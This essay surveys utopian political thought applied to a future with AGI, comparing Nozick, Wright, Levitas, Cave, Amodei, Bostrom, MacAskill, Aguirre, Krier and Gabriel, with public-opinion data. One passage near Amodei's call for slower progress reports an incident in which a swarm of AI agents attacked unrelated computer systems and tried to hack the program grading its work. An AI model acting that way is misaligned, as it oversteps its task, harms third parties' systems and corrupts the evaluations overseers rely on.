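The American philosopher Robert Nozick relied on people's freedom to leave. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he lists very different people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso and Moses, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He thinks it couldn't, so he rejects the idea of a single ideal society.

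His argument begins with a fantasy in which anyone can create a world by imagining it, and everyone in that world can do the same and leave. A world lasts only if nobody in it would rather live in another they could create. This gives each person bargaining power. Suppose the other members of a community get benefits worth 1,000 without Ana and 1,012 with her, before they give her a share. If they offer her 5, a rival community that would gain as much from her can offer 8. If she demands 15, both communities are better off without her. Competition for members pushes her share towards the 12 she adds, so nobody can exploit her for long.

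Real people can't create worlds, and moving is expensive. Nozick's nearest equivalent is a minimal state that protects people from force, theft and fraud, and lets them found, join and leave communities as they like. He calls this a filter rather than a design. People try many ways of living, abandon the bad ones and copy the good ones, and nobody has to know in advance which are good. A community can be communist or strictly religious, as long as its members chose it and can leave. The framework has room for utopians who try to persuade others and for those who only want their own community to exist, but it excludes those who would use force.

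In the country without jobs, one town might ban AGI from its workshops, another might share the income from its machines equally, and a third might ask everyone for ten hours of service a week. Anyone who found one town a prison could move to another, which is a good answer to Kelly.

But AGI damages the mechanism. Ana had bargaining power because of what she added to a community, and most people's main economic contribution is their work. If machines do the work, a rich town has little economic reason to admit a newcomer who owns nothing. It might still want her as a neighbour or a friend, but she could also find that no community will take her, even though she is free to leave any of them. A minimal state is not allowed to tax the rich towns to help her. Children are also a difficulty, as Nozick acknowledged, because they did not choose the community they grow up in.

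### Wright's real utopias

Erik Olin Wright, a Marxist sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, relied on testing institutions. From the early 1990s he ran a project on what he called "real utopias", and he set out the theory in *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010). He looked for institutions that people have already built, or could build now, on the principles of a better society. His examples include Wikipedia, the worker-owned Mondragon cooperatives in the Basque Country and Porto Alegre in Brazil, where residents began in 1989 to help decide how the city spent its investment budget.

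Wright judged such proposals by three standards:

- Desirability: would it be good, by the moral principles its supporters hold, if it worked as they hope?
- Viability: if people set it up, would it keep producing the intended results, or would side effects undo it?
- Achievability: can people get there from here, given who has power and who would resist?

Each standard is harder to meet than the one before. Plenty of desirable schemes aren't viable, and many viable ones have no coalition behind them. Wright thought studying viability was the most useful job for scholars, partly because it can change how achievable a scheme is, since people rarely fight for something they believe could never work.

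He applied these standards to an unconditional basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether they work or not. He found it desirable because people who can live without a job can refuse a bad one. A standard doubt about its viability is that too many people would stop working, and the economy could no longer support the payment. AGI would weaken that doubt but raise another, because a tax on wages can't fund much when few people earn them. A basic income may also become harder to achieve as AGI spreads, since workers whom employers no longer need can't exert pressure by striking. A supporter who accepted this would try to win a basic income early.

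Webb admired Wright's concept but described the project's six volumes, published between 1995 and 2009, as evidence of the "thorough domestication" of utopia. Wright has a partial defence, because he counted a reform as a real utopia only if it moved power over the economy from owners and officials to ordinary people acting together. Evening classes for displaced workers would probably fail that test, but giving those workers a vote on how AGI companies operate might pass.

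### Levitas's method

The British sociologist Ruth Levitas sees criticism as the safeguard. In *Where there is no vision, the people perish* (2017), she argues that most utopias are hypotheses, which opponents misdescribe as plans. She calls the work of imagining a better society the "Imaginary Reconstitution of Society" and divides it into three modes.

The architectural mode describes an alternative society as a whole system. For the country without jobs, a writer would have to say who looks after frail old people, what teenagers study for, and where taxes come from. Working this out exposes conflicts that a list of separate policies can hide. The archaeological mode uncovers the utopias implicit in other people's proposals. A politician who answers every question about AGI by promising retraining assumes that everybody has a job in a good society, and might not defend that view if someone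 stated it openly. The ontological mode examines what each utopia assumes about human beings, for instance that they need to feel needed.

Levitas expects every utopia to fail under this treatment, and sees that as a strength. She quotes H. G. Wells, who held that the proper method of sociology was to create utopias and criticise them exhaustively. Nobody should want to carry out a utopia in full. Its purpose is to let people look at the present from outside it and learn to want different things, which the French philosopher Miguel Abensour called "the education of desire".

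Levitas's own views on work bear directly on the example. Much necessary work has never been paid, above all looking after children and the old, and she wants society to value it properly. She therefore favours a basic income, which she thinks would free people "to think about what they really wanted to do". On her account, people in a country that had lost most of its paid work would still have plenty to do, but they would have to stop treating a wage as the sign that something was worth doing.

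Levitas's reply to the charge of totalitarianism depends partly on how she defines utopia. Popper attacked blueprints, and if utopias aren't blueprints, he and Levitas disagree less than it seems. She is also less modest than the word "method" suggests. She quotes with approval David Harvey's claim that nobody can build an anti-capitalist order without "seizing state power", and once people have done that, they can't take it back as they could a failed hypothesis. The education of desire is risky too. An official who believed in it too strongly could dismiss every complaint from people who missed their jobs by saying they had not yet learned what to want.

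### Which of these does Cave resemble?

Cave's summary doesn't name Nozick, Wright or Levitas. It is furthest from Nozick, because "we must decide what transformations we want" calls for a collective decision, which Nozick hoped to avoid. The plural "visions of utopia" has something of Nozick's variety, but it fits Levitas's view equally well.

*The dystopian fantasy of uselessness*, a comment piece on AI and work on FT中文网, the Financial Times's Chinese site, provides better evidence. Its writer is a director of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity and a co-author of *Should You Choose to Live Forever?*, a description that fits only Cave. The piece argues that fears of a meaningless life after AGI depend on three mistakes. People assume that an activity matters only if they are the best at it, though Go is still immensely popular ten years after a computer beat champion Lee Se-dol.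 They assume that meaning requires a struggle to survive. And they treat today's jobs as the model of worthwhile activity, although most of those jobs have existed for only a few decades.

Cave uncovers an assumption about jobs and asks whether anyone would defend it, which is almost exactly Levitas's archaeological mode. Some of his evidence is too weak for his argument. He points out that the old, many of whom have stopped working, are the happiest age group in many rich countries. But most retired people have a pension and a working life behind them, unlike a 20-year-old who can't get a first job.

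Cave's policy proposals are closer to Wright. He calls better welfare, such as a universal basic income, "necessary but not sufficient", and also proposes adult education, urban design that supports community, more say for residents in how their neighbourhoods develop, and better access to nature. Porto Alegre would be a natural example of giving residents more say. Cave therefore seems to question the present as Levitas does and to propose institutions roughly like those Wright studied.

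Webb would object to much of that list, since city councils already run evening classes and look after parks. Cave says that AI should make people rethink economic and social systems, but he does not discuss who would own the machines. On this evidence, his utopia would change how people spend their time much more than who has power over them.

### What each official would do first

The blueprint utopian in the example starts with the design. She sets a date for the end of wage labour, fixes everyone's income and rewrites the school curriculum for a life of leisure. Hardly any evidence would make her change course. If people are unhappy in the third year, she can say they are still adjusting or opponents are sabotaging the plan. She could accept an engineer's evidence that a particular machine doesn't work, but no evidence that people would rather have jobs, because she settled that question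 when she made the design.

The piecemeal reformer starts with lost income, the harm that is easiest to see. Two works from Google DeepMind economists come close to a manual for this reformer. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, compare eleven policies by their effect on people's agency and democratic power, their effect on welfare, their feasibility, and how well they would last across different scenarios. A research paper with the same title covers twenty-four measures and a range of futures from mild disruption to an economy without human labour. It recommends moving in phases and choosing what a government would least regret whichever future arrived, beginning with a negative income tax. Under such a tax, the tax office pays people who earn less than a set amount, and the payment shrinks as they earn more. The paper's rankings come from an automated assessment by multiple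 AI agents, so they are more a reason to try the policy than evidence that it works.

The reformer would change the plan if the payments failed to reach people or cost too much, and would need to watch the right figures. Imas expects AI's effects to appear in wages before employment, so a reformer who waits for unemployment to rise will probably start late.

Cost is a serious problem, as some invented figures show. Suppose the scheme guarantees £12,000 a year and withdraws 50p for each pound earned, so that payments stop at £24,000. If 100 workers each earn £24,000, the scheme pays out nothing. If AGI takes 60 of their jobs, the scheme pays out £720,000 a year, while the other 40 workers earn a total of £960,000. Covering the bill from their wages would take a 75 per cent tax. If their pay also falls to £16,000 each, the bill rises to £880,000 and their total wages drop to £640,000, so even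 a 100 per cent tax would not cover it. The money then has to come from the owners of the AGI systems, and a reformer who set out only to relieve poverty has to deal with the question of ownership that Webb accused reformers of avoiding.

The pragmatic utopian would probably begin with the same payment, because people need to eat in the meantime. She would differ from the reformer when two measures relieved the same harm equally well. Suppose the government could either subsidise employers to keep people in jobs that machines could do or spend the same sum on an unconditional income, and either would end poverty among the displaced. The reformer could choose either, but the pragmatic utopian has to ask what kind of society each would lead to. If she is humble about the answer, she might try each in a different region for ten years and record how people spent their time, whom they saw, and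 whether they could safely refuse an employer or an official, as well as what they earned.

She should also write down in advance what would count against her vision. If she favoured the unconditional income, she might agree to reconsider should most people in that region still want their old jobs back after five years. She would then be changing her goal as well as the policy, which the blueprint utopian would never allow and the reformer has no need to do. The result would not be decisive, because a region whose neighbours still have ordinary jobs is a poor model of a country where almost nobody does.

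Other evidence would matter more to the pragmatic utopian than to the reformer. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*, distinguish AI's competence at individual skills from AI agents' ability to coordinate with each other. Firms have usually stopped growing when it became harder to organise work inside the company than to buy it from outside. Imas says agents that coordinated well enough could remove that limit. A few enormous firms might then do most of the country's work. Poverty figures could look excellent even then, but a pragmatic utopian who wanted people to have some power over their own lives would have to treat this concentration as a failure.

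So the two officials would do nearly the same things in the first year, and perhaps for longer if the reformer used criteria as broad as those of Jacobs and Imas, which already include democratic power. They would disagree about an offer that solved the immediate problem. Suppose the three largest AGI companies promised to house and feed everyone well, permanently, if the government agreed to leave them alone. A reformer concerned only with poverty would have good reason to accept. A pragmatic utopian would have to refuse, or at least bargain for much more, and be able to explain to people who needed the food why the offer was not good enough.

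## How does it differ from other accounts of a good future with advanced AI?

Cave wants people to choose a better future together, since they need some idea of one to turn down a permanent offer of food and housing. Few other writers on advanced AI focus on that choice. Dario Amodei describes the benefits in detail but says less about choosing among them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world with no practical problems left and asks what people would do in it. The philosopher William MacAskill estimates how much humanity could lose even if it survives. The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants people to refuse AGI and build safer tools. Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, would rather help people bargain over their differences than have them agree on a single future.

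### Hopes and their matching fears

Some of Cave's own earlier research is useful for testing these accounts. In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), Cave and Kanta Dihal, then a colleague at the Leverhulme Centre, surveyed about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, mostly from the English-speaking West. They found four common hopes for AI and paired each with a fear:

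- **Immortality and inhumanity.** AI helps people live much longer, but they change so much along the way that they lose what made them human.
- **Ease and obsolescence.** Machines free people from work, and then nobody needs the people.
- **Gratification and alienation.** Machines become such good company that people stop wanting each other's.
- **Dominance and uprising.** AI gives its owners power over their enemies until it turns on the owners.

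Cave and Dihal thought that a hope usually turns into its paired fear when people lose control of the technology. Pairing the hopes and fears took a lot of judgement, and researchers who read mainly Chinese or Nigerian fiction might have come up with different pairs. But the British public did respond to them. When Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan surveyed 1,078 people about all eight hopes and fears, only easier lives and longer lives caused more excitement than concern.

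### How much should a vision spell out?

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei promises ease and a longer life, and gives figures. He says at the start that he had mostly avoided the subject because an AI company that talks about its product's benefits can sound like a propagandist, and because he disliked hearing AI leaders speak "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He still wrote the essay because he thought fear was not enough to motivate people and they needed something to fight for. Cave makes much the same complaint about the goal of averting apocalypse.

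Amodei's essay assumes "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and can run as millions of copies. He argues that such a system would still face delays because cells grow at their own speed, some data doesn't exist yet, and clinical trials need patients and permission.

Even so, Amodei expects biology to speed up about tenfold. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in the field. Many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. With many more talented researchers, he thinks, 50 to 100 years of progress could happen in 5 to 10. He doubts it could happen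 in one, because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. The likely results he lists include the end of most cancers, cures for most mental illness and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

Amodei's picture is specific enough to check. In what he calls a dream scenario, poor countries grow by 20 per cent a year, and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. Starting from the $2,000 he gives for the region, 20 per cent growth leads to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure was around $13,000 when he wrote, so ten years is about right and five is far too few. Population growth would make it take longer still. A promise to "reduce global poverty" would have been too vague to check in this way. Amodei says he included details because a concrete vision helps discussion more than a heavily hedged one.

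Cave has less to say about what people should do when they want different things. He grants that his vision contains "values and political choices that not everyone will agree with", but thinks that many attempts to imagine a good world reach roughly the same conclusions. It is easy to agree that children should not die of preventable diseases, and then that everyone's children deserve protection. He believes that other simple intuitions lead similarly to democracy and the rule of law.

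That is convincing for malaria, but less so for the treatments he expects to make healthy people calmer, more focused or more often joyful. Two people who both want a cure for depression might disagree about whether a widow should take something that ends her grief in a week. The fear of inhumanity applies here, and a shared dislike of disease won't resolve their disagreement. Amodei also leaves most questions about the economy open. He writes that the present system will stop making sense once AI can do almost everything cheaply, and that a universal basic income is probably only a small part of the answer. He calls for a wider conversation about the rest, and Cave's essay could contribute to it.

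In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that technology can do nearly anything physics allows and that politics has gone well too, then asks what would be left for people to do. The book has almost nothing on how to reach such a world. Losing jobs is only the first stage. Nobody would need to exercise if a drug kept them fit, or to study if knowledge could be put straight into their brains. A machine might be better than a parent at settling a baby. Bostrom calls this "deep redundancy" because people would lose the practical reasons for much of what they do in their free time, as well as for their work.

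Bostrom answers that people could still enjoy themselves, take in beautiful or interesting things, and do some activities for their own sake. They could also set themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. Some purposes would survive because they involve other people. If a man promised his grandmother that he would look after her garden himself, a robot can't keep the promise for him. Bostrom thinks urgent needs currently hide much of the value in lives like this.

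Cave's argument about meaning in the Financial Times piece relied on the continuing popularity of Go, which players can enjoy getting better at even if a computer will always beat them. Bostrom's world is a harder test because players could buy a champion's skill in an afternoon, and would have to keep refusing it to keep the pleasure of learning. Cave's evidence fits a world where only the machines have changed. That world will probably come first, so he can reasonably leave Bostrom's for later.

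According to The Independent, Bostrom ends up asking about the best "trajectory" instead of the best state of affairs. Cave also leaves the end point open, since he emphasizes the conditions for flourishing. But Bostrom assumes good government from the start, so his account is little help in deciding what a government should do first.

### Is survival enough?

MacAskill has the most direct argument for Cave's claim that averting apocalypse is not enough. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, he recommends working on how good the future is if humanity survives, as a complement to preventing extinction and similar catastrophes. His model is one line:

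expected value of the future = S × F

S is the chance that humanity survives, and F, for flourishing, is the average value of the future if it does. Extinction scores 0, and the best future humanity could feasibly reach scores 1. A future that scores 0.5 is as good as a 50% chance of that best future and a 50% chance of extinction.

MacAskill illustrates the model with an 80 per cent chance of survival and a flourishing score of only 10 per cent:

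1. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08.
2. If people made survival certain and changed nothing else, it would rise to 1 × 0.1, or 0.10. The gain is 0.02.
3. If they made the surviving future as good as possible but left the risk of extinction at 20 per cent, it would rise to 0.8 × 1, or 0.80. The gain is 0.72.

On these numbers, the loss from a disappointing future is 36 times the loss from extinction.

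The ratio of 36 depends heavily on the flourishing score of 10 per cent. With a score of 50 per cent, the ratio falls to 4. The two losses are equal when the chance of survival equals the flourishing score; otherwise, whichever is lower is the bigger problem. Someone who puts survival at 80 per cent but expects survivors to achieve 90 per cent of what is possible should worry more about extinction. So MacAskill could agree with such a person about every danger and still disagree about priorities, because they disagree about how much survivors will achieve.

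MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that a society could look like a utopia to most people and still lose most of its potential value through one moral mistake. Slave-owning societies made such a mistake, and many of their members didn't notice. A future society might make another by mistreating digital minds, if those turn out to have feelings.

Suppose a good future depends on five things, such as freedom and the treatment of animals, and humanity gets each of them 60 per cent right. Multiplying the five scores gives about 8 per cent, while averaging them gives 60 per cent. Multiplying makes sense if failing badly at one thing can spoil all the rest, as slavery might. But a society that treats people well and animals cruelly doesn't seem to have lost nearly all its value, so for many combinations a result between the two is more plausible.

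The model also makes several assumptions:

- There is a single scale for futures. Berlin would have objected at once, since he thought that liberty and equality often have no common measure.
- People can change survival and flourishing separately. In practice a policy may affect both. A dictatorship with total surveillance might be very good at preventing engineered plagues.
- What people do soon will last. If later generations can redo everything, improving their starting point is worth much less.
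- Few surviving futures are worse than extinction. The scale can run below zero, but a serious chance of permanent tyranny would lower F and could make survival itself a bad bet.

MacAskill defends the third assumption by arguing that an AGI system could enforce the same constitution indefinitely, whereas rulers die and their successors change course.

The main objection is that the model measures the size of each problem but not whether anyone can solve it. With MacAskill's numbers, one extra percentage point of flourishing is worth eight times as much as one of survival (0.008 against 0.001). But if the same money could buy either a full point of survival or a twentieth of a point of flourishing, it would be better spent on survival. People know some ways to reduce the risk of extinction, such as screening orders for dangerous DNA. It is much less clear what anyone could do this year to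 improve the treatment of digital minds in 2200.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the part of the series on practical steps, partly concedes this. MacAskill offers its ideas as a "proof of concept" and says that the most important next step is often more research. The proposals he lists first, which include preventing an autocracy after AGI, would keep options open by delaying events that could force civilisation onto one path. This is a sensible reply, because people can guard against a permanent dictatorship without knowing what the best future looks like. The difference from ordinary safety work is also smaller than 36 to 1 suggests, since many people who worry about extinction want to prevent dictatorship too.

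Under the formula alone, doubling flourishing from 0.1 to 0.2 would make up for halving the chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.4, because both products are 0.08. Hardly anyone would accept an extra 40 per cent chance of being killed for that, and Berlin warned about leaders who reason this way. Forethought adds that some of its ideas may conflict with reducing existential risk, and that people should consider all the effects of their actions. That is a reason to use the model to notice a neglected problem rather than as a rule for trading lives for a better possible future.

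Cave can rely on a much weaker premise than MacAskill. If flourishing is anything below 1 on MacAskill's scale, there is more to want than survival, which is all Cave needs to say that surviving is "not enough". The stronger claim, that visions of a good future deserve as much effort as safety, requires a low score and some reason to think that visions would raise it. The two also mean different things by flourishing. A world where everyone was healthy, free and fond of their neighbours might satisfy Cave, while MacAskill could give it a low score because it had left most of what was possible undone. On some moral views, the best feasible future might consist mostly of digital minds, which many people would see as the fear of inhumanity come true.

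### Does a good future need AGI?

Cave writes "if AGI is to transform society", but Aguirre argues that people could decide it won't. In *Keep The Future Human* (2025), he argues for "closing the gates" to AGI and superintelligence. He thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence in one system. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive, and a program that predicts protein shapes is very good at that one task but pursues no plans. People can control tools like these and gain a great deal from them.

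Aguirre proposes legal limits on the computation that companies may use: 10²⁷ operations to train a system and 10²⁰ operations per second to run it. Companies would also face strict liability for harm from systems that combined all three properties, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. He points out that governments already restrict some things that science makes possible, including the genetic engineering of humans. Deciding not to build AGI would be a choice about the future in Cave's sense, and people could make it without first agreeing on a utopia.

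Using AI only as a tool could mean slower progress in biology. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein program, is good evidence for Aguirre's view, and Amodei calls it perhaps the most powerful example so far of AI transforming biology. But Amodei says the most common misunderstanding of his own view is to treat AI as a tool for analysing data. He expects the tenfold gain to come from AI that does a biologist's whole job, including choosing and running the experiments. If good tools only doubled the output of human biologists, the progress he hopes to see in 5 to 10 years would take 25 to 50, and many people who are ill now would not live to benefit.

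Aguirre has a strong reply. A society can wait 30 years and still build AGI, but it can't go back if it builds AGI and loses control. MacAskill's formula also seems to favour waiting, because 30 years is a tiny part of a long future and even a small increase in the chance of survival would outweigh the delay. But this reasoning gives little weight to the patients and assumes that the limits hold. A fixed cap on computation gets weaker as engineers learn to get more from the same amount of computation, and every large country with the necessary chips would have to enforce it.

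Amodei has moved part of the way towards Aguirre. In 2024 he thought that the basic development of AI was close to inevitable, and that he could do more good by working on the risks. He later described his 2024 essay, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, as the dream of a civilisation that had already reached adulthood and dealt with those risks. In September 2026 he called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, though he still expected cures for most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading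 its work. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

He had earlier seen little point in a pause, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He wrote that the 2026 models are "an almost endless gold mine" of such lessons, so an extra year or two would be worth having, mostly for safety research. He also said that society must have a say in how people use AI and that slower progress would give the public time to deliberate.

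The follow-up was more specific about safety than about that deliberation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation built on risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on self-improving AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei had also disclosed a training delay, so the slowdown had some practical effect. But none of the five principles gives the public a way to say what it wants AI for. Amodei still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

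A footnote in Amodei's 2024 essay contains another argument for going slowly. He wrote that the changes he described were probably close to the fastest that society could absorb without extreme turbulence. If progress has since become much faster than he expected, pacing might be necessary to reach the good future as well as to avoid the bad one.

### Who chooses, and can they change their minds?

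Krier's approach needs the least agreement. His *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle many conflicts by private deals if making the deals cost nothing. Usually, making them costs too much. Suppose a music festival would earn an extra £50,000 by playing until two in the morning, and each of 400 neighbours would accept £100 for the lost sleep. The festival could pay them all and keep £10,000. But if finding and negotiating with each neighbour costs £30, that adds £12,000 and the festival would lose £2,000. Krier expects personal AI agents to make such negotiations almost free, so that people could settle many disputes without a ban or a vote.

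He wants bargaining to work alongside government, not replace it. The law sets outer limits, competing providers and communities add their own rules within them, and each person's agent follows that person's wishes within both. Nobody has to set one closing time for all festivals, and a village that values quiet can ask for more money.

The price a neighbour will accept also depends on how poor they are. One who is behind on the rent might accept £20, while a rich one holds out for £500, though both lose the same amount of sleep. If the law gave the festival a right to make noise, the neighbours would have to raise more than £50,000 to stop it. Somebody must settle who owns what before the bargaining starts, and after AGI that would include who owns the machines. As in Nozick's framework, people without wages would have little to bargain with, however good their agents were, so the fear of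 obsolescence returns in a new form. There is also some risk of alienation if neighbours leave their software to handle disputes they used to argue out in person.

Deals can expire, so Krier's approach has some protection against lock-in, a state in which one set of values or rulers becomes very hard to replace. Amodei's 2024 plan is much more exposed. He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain the lead in powerful AI, use it for military superiority, and offer its benefits to countries that supported the coalition. If this succeeded, it might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead. He was trying to prevent AI-powered dictatorship, which is a worse kind of lock-in because voters in a democracy can at least replace their leaders. But if the democracies of 1900 had won a permanent advantage, they might have locked in the values of a time when most of them denied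 women the vote and several ruled empires whose subjects had no say. The plan also relies on the hope of dominance, which Cave and Dihal paired with the fear of uprising. The swarm incident made that fear harder to dismiss.

The six accounts compare as follows.

| Account | How specific is the picture? | Is AGI taken as given? | Who chooses? | What guards against lock-in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | Conditions for flourishing, several visions | Only as an "if" | People collectively | Humility |
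| Amodei | Very, with dates and growth rates | Yes, but more slowly since 2026 | Democracies and AI companies, with individuals free to opt out | Elections |
| Bostrom | Detailed about purpose, vague about institutions | Yes, and far more | Left open | Attention to trajectories |
| MacAskill | A scale for comparing futures | Mostly | Later generations, if options stay open | Delaying irreversible decisions |
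| Aguirre | Detailed about what to forbid | No | Governments, soon | Not building AGI |
| Krier | A detailed process with open results | Yes | Individuals, through their agents | Competition and new deals |

Aguirre's safeguard is the strongest against rule by machines, but it protects less against rule by people. A government could use obedient tools to watch its citizens without building AGI, and enforcing a worldwide limit on computation might also require a lot of surveillance.

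Humility is the weakest entry in the last column. Cave asks people to make large decisions early, when they know least, and even if they are humble, they can't ensure that their successors will be. A utopian agenda would need a rule that still worked after the people who wrote it had gone. It could, for example, give every item an end date. A programme to replace classrooms with AI tutors could lapse after ten years unless a new vote renewed it, with enough ordinary schools kept open in the meantime to make ending the programme practical.

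## Who would decide which changes people want?

A rule that programmes lapse unless a new vote renews them leaves open who would vote. In the essay's summary, Cave writes that "we" must decide, without naming a parliament or other body or describing a procedure.

"We" could mean the citizens of one country, but British voters have no direct say over the American companies that build most of the strongest AI systems. If it means everyone alive, there is no parliament that represents them all. Cave has studied how depictions of intelligent machines leave people out, so he presumably wants the group to be wide. Even a vote of everyone alive would exclude people not yet born, who may have to live with the results the longest.

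Even when it is clear who belongs to a group, the group may not want any one thing. Suppose a country can use the first gains from AGI for a shorter working week, longer lives or higher incomes. A third of voters rank them in that order. Another third rank longer lives first, then higher incomes, then a shorter week. The rest rank higher incomes first, then a shorter week, then longer lives. Two thirds of voters prefer a shorter week to longer lives, two thirds prefer longer lives to higher incomes, and two thirds prefer higher incomes to a shorter week, so every option loses to another. If parliament votes on two options at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner.

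The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. It doesn't arise in every vote, but it makes writing a "utopian agenda" more political than it sounds.

### Gabriel on choosing values fairly

Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at Google DeepMind, has worked on whose values an AI system should follow, a narrower version of Cave's problem. Baird (2026) writes in *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’* that Gabriel taught political theory at Oxford and did crisis work for the United Nations in Sudan and Lebanon before a friend suggested applying to DeepMind in 2017.

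Researchers call the task of making AI systems do what people want "alignment", and many treated it as an engineering problem. In the 2020 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel argued that engineers can't avoid moral choices. Huxiu's *人工智能时代，哲学能做什么？* (2026), a Chinese translation of Baird's profile, gives an example. Engineers usually train AI to maximise a score. That suits utilitarianism, which judges actions by their total good and bad effects, much better than it suits a morality of rights, in which some actions are wrong however much good they do. An engineer who never thought about ethics could therefore still build a system that leaned towards utilitarianism.

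Gabriel thinks the hard question is how to find principles that people with different beliefs could all accept as fair, rather than which side is right. People who are free to think for themselves will keep disagreeing about morality even when they are reasonable and well informed, which the philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Someone who did discover the true morality would still have to force it on everyone who wasn't convinced. In the 2020 paper, Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles. One is to look for values that most cultures already share, such as basic human rights. Another is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society, and the third is to combine people's actual views by voting.

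This helps Cave because a fair procedure doesn't need a common measure of liberty and equality, which Berlin thought did not exist. But people disagree about procedures too. A believer who thinks scripture should settle how people live has no obvious reason to accept a method that begins by setting scripture aside. Gabriel's approach works best where people care more about living peacefully with their neighbours than about winning. They often do, which is why the losers of an election usually accept the result.

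### Companies that act first

A fair procedure has little effect if the important decisions come before it. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to release ChatGPT in November 2022, and the product had more than 100 million users within two months. According to Huxiu, this success made DeepMind reconsider its plans and drew it into a fierce commercial race. Huxiu's *当资本与政治争夺AI，谁有权决定它相信什么？* (2026), another version of the profile, adds that Demis Hassabis admits the competition has departed from his original plan to weigh each step more carefully. An ordinary voter has reason to feel powerless if the head of a leading laboratory couldn't get the transition he wanted.

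Private promises have not been a reliable substitute for public control. When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, the terms ruled out military use. Google has since agreed to let the US military use its AI for any lawful government purpose, and Huxiu mentions discontent about this inside the company.

O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Anyone who believes both claims will think the public has nothing to decide. The second claim is easier to doubt, since a government could set safety rules even if it couldn't stop the technology.

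Some decisions also can't be undone. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't call the copies back. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that developing smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone, and he expects the answers to those questions to come too late. If he is right, people who wait for good evidence before they vote may lose the chance to vote.

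One response is to make irreversible changes harder to approve. A country might let a simple majority approve a trial of AI tutors, but require two votes five years apart before giving an AI system permanent control of anything. This would work only if companies and other countries respected the waiting period.

### What surveys can settle

Polling is the cheapest way to find out what people want, and Cave has tried it. In the British survey of hopes and fears they published in 2019, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal also asked respondents what AI was and whether they could influence it. Only 42 per cent gave a plausible definition, and 25 per cent thought it meant robots. Respondents felt they had no control over how AI developed. Some blamed the power of companies or governments, and others thought technology takes its own course.

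More people now use AI, but this has not made them enthusiastic about it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) is based on a February survey of 5,119 US adults from a nationally representative panel. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), the survey found that 49 per cent used chatbots, 40 per cent thought AI would make society worse, and nearly two thirds thought it was advancing too quickly. In a second Pew survey, of 3,488 adults in June, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned.

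People have little trust in the institutions that might act for them. In the February survey, 67 per cent did not trust the government to regulate AI and 59 per cent did not trust companies to manage it responsibly. If everyone answered both questions, at least 26 per cent distrusted both. In a separate survey of Americans, Anthropic found that only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. On most questions, the answers did not divide along the usual party lines. People wanted AI's benefits, feared disruption and wanted companies to be accountable.

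These results are enough to reject any claim that the public has asked AI companies to choose its future. They also pose a problem for people who expect democracy to deliver a utopia. In *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy*, a London conference speech given days after Cave's essay came out, Hughes (2026) calls democratic control the central political question and hopes that democratic movements will build a world of universal flourishing without scarcity. But a public that thinks AI is moving too fast might use its control to slow everything down. Cave would have to accept that as a legitimate choice, even if little of a utopian agenda could then be carried out.

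We can't learn much from Pew's figures or the 15 per cent about what kind of society people would like. Anthropic came closer to finding out with a much bigger study. In December 2025 it invited users of Claude, its chatbot, to talk to an AI interviewer, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part in one week. According to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, one question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude then sorted the answers into categories, and Anthropic says its researchers help to check and interpret what the tool finds.

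According to daily.dev's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the most common wish was to excel at work, at 19 per cent. Help with managing life and help with personal change got 14 per cent each, and 81 per cent said AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, one American freelancer credits Claude with leading to a correct diagnosis after more than nine years of wrong ones. People's hopes also came with worries, such as emotional support with a fear of dependence and economic opportunity with a fear of losing work, which resemble the pairs Cave and Dihal found in fiction.

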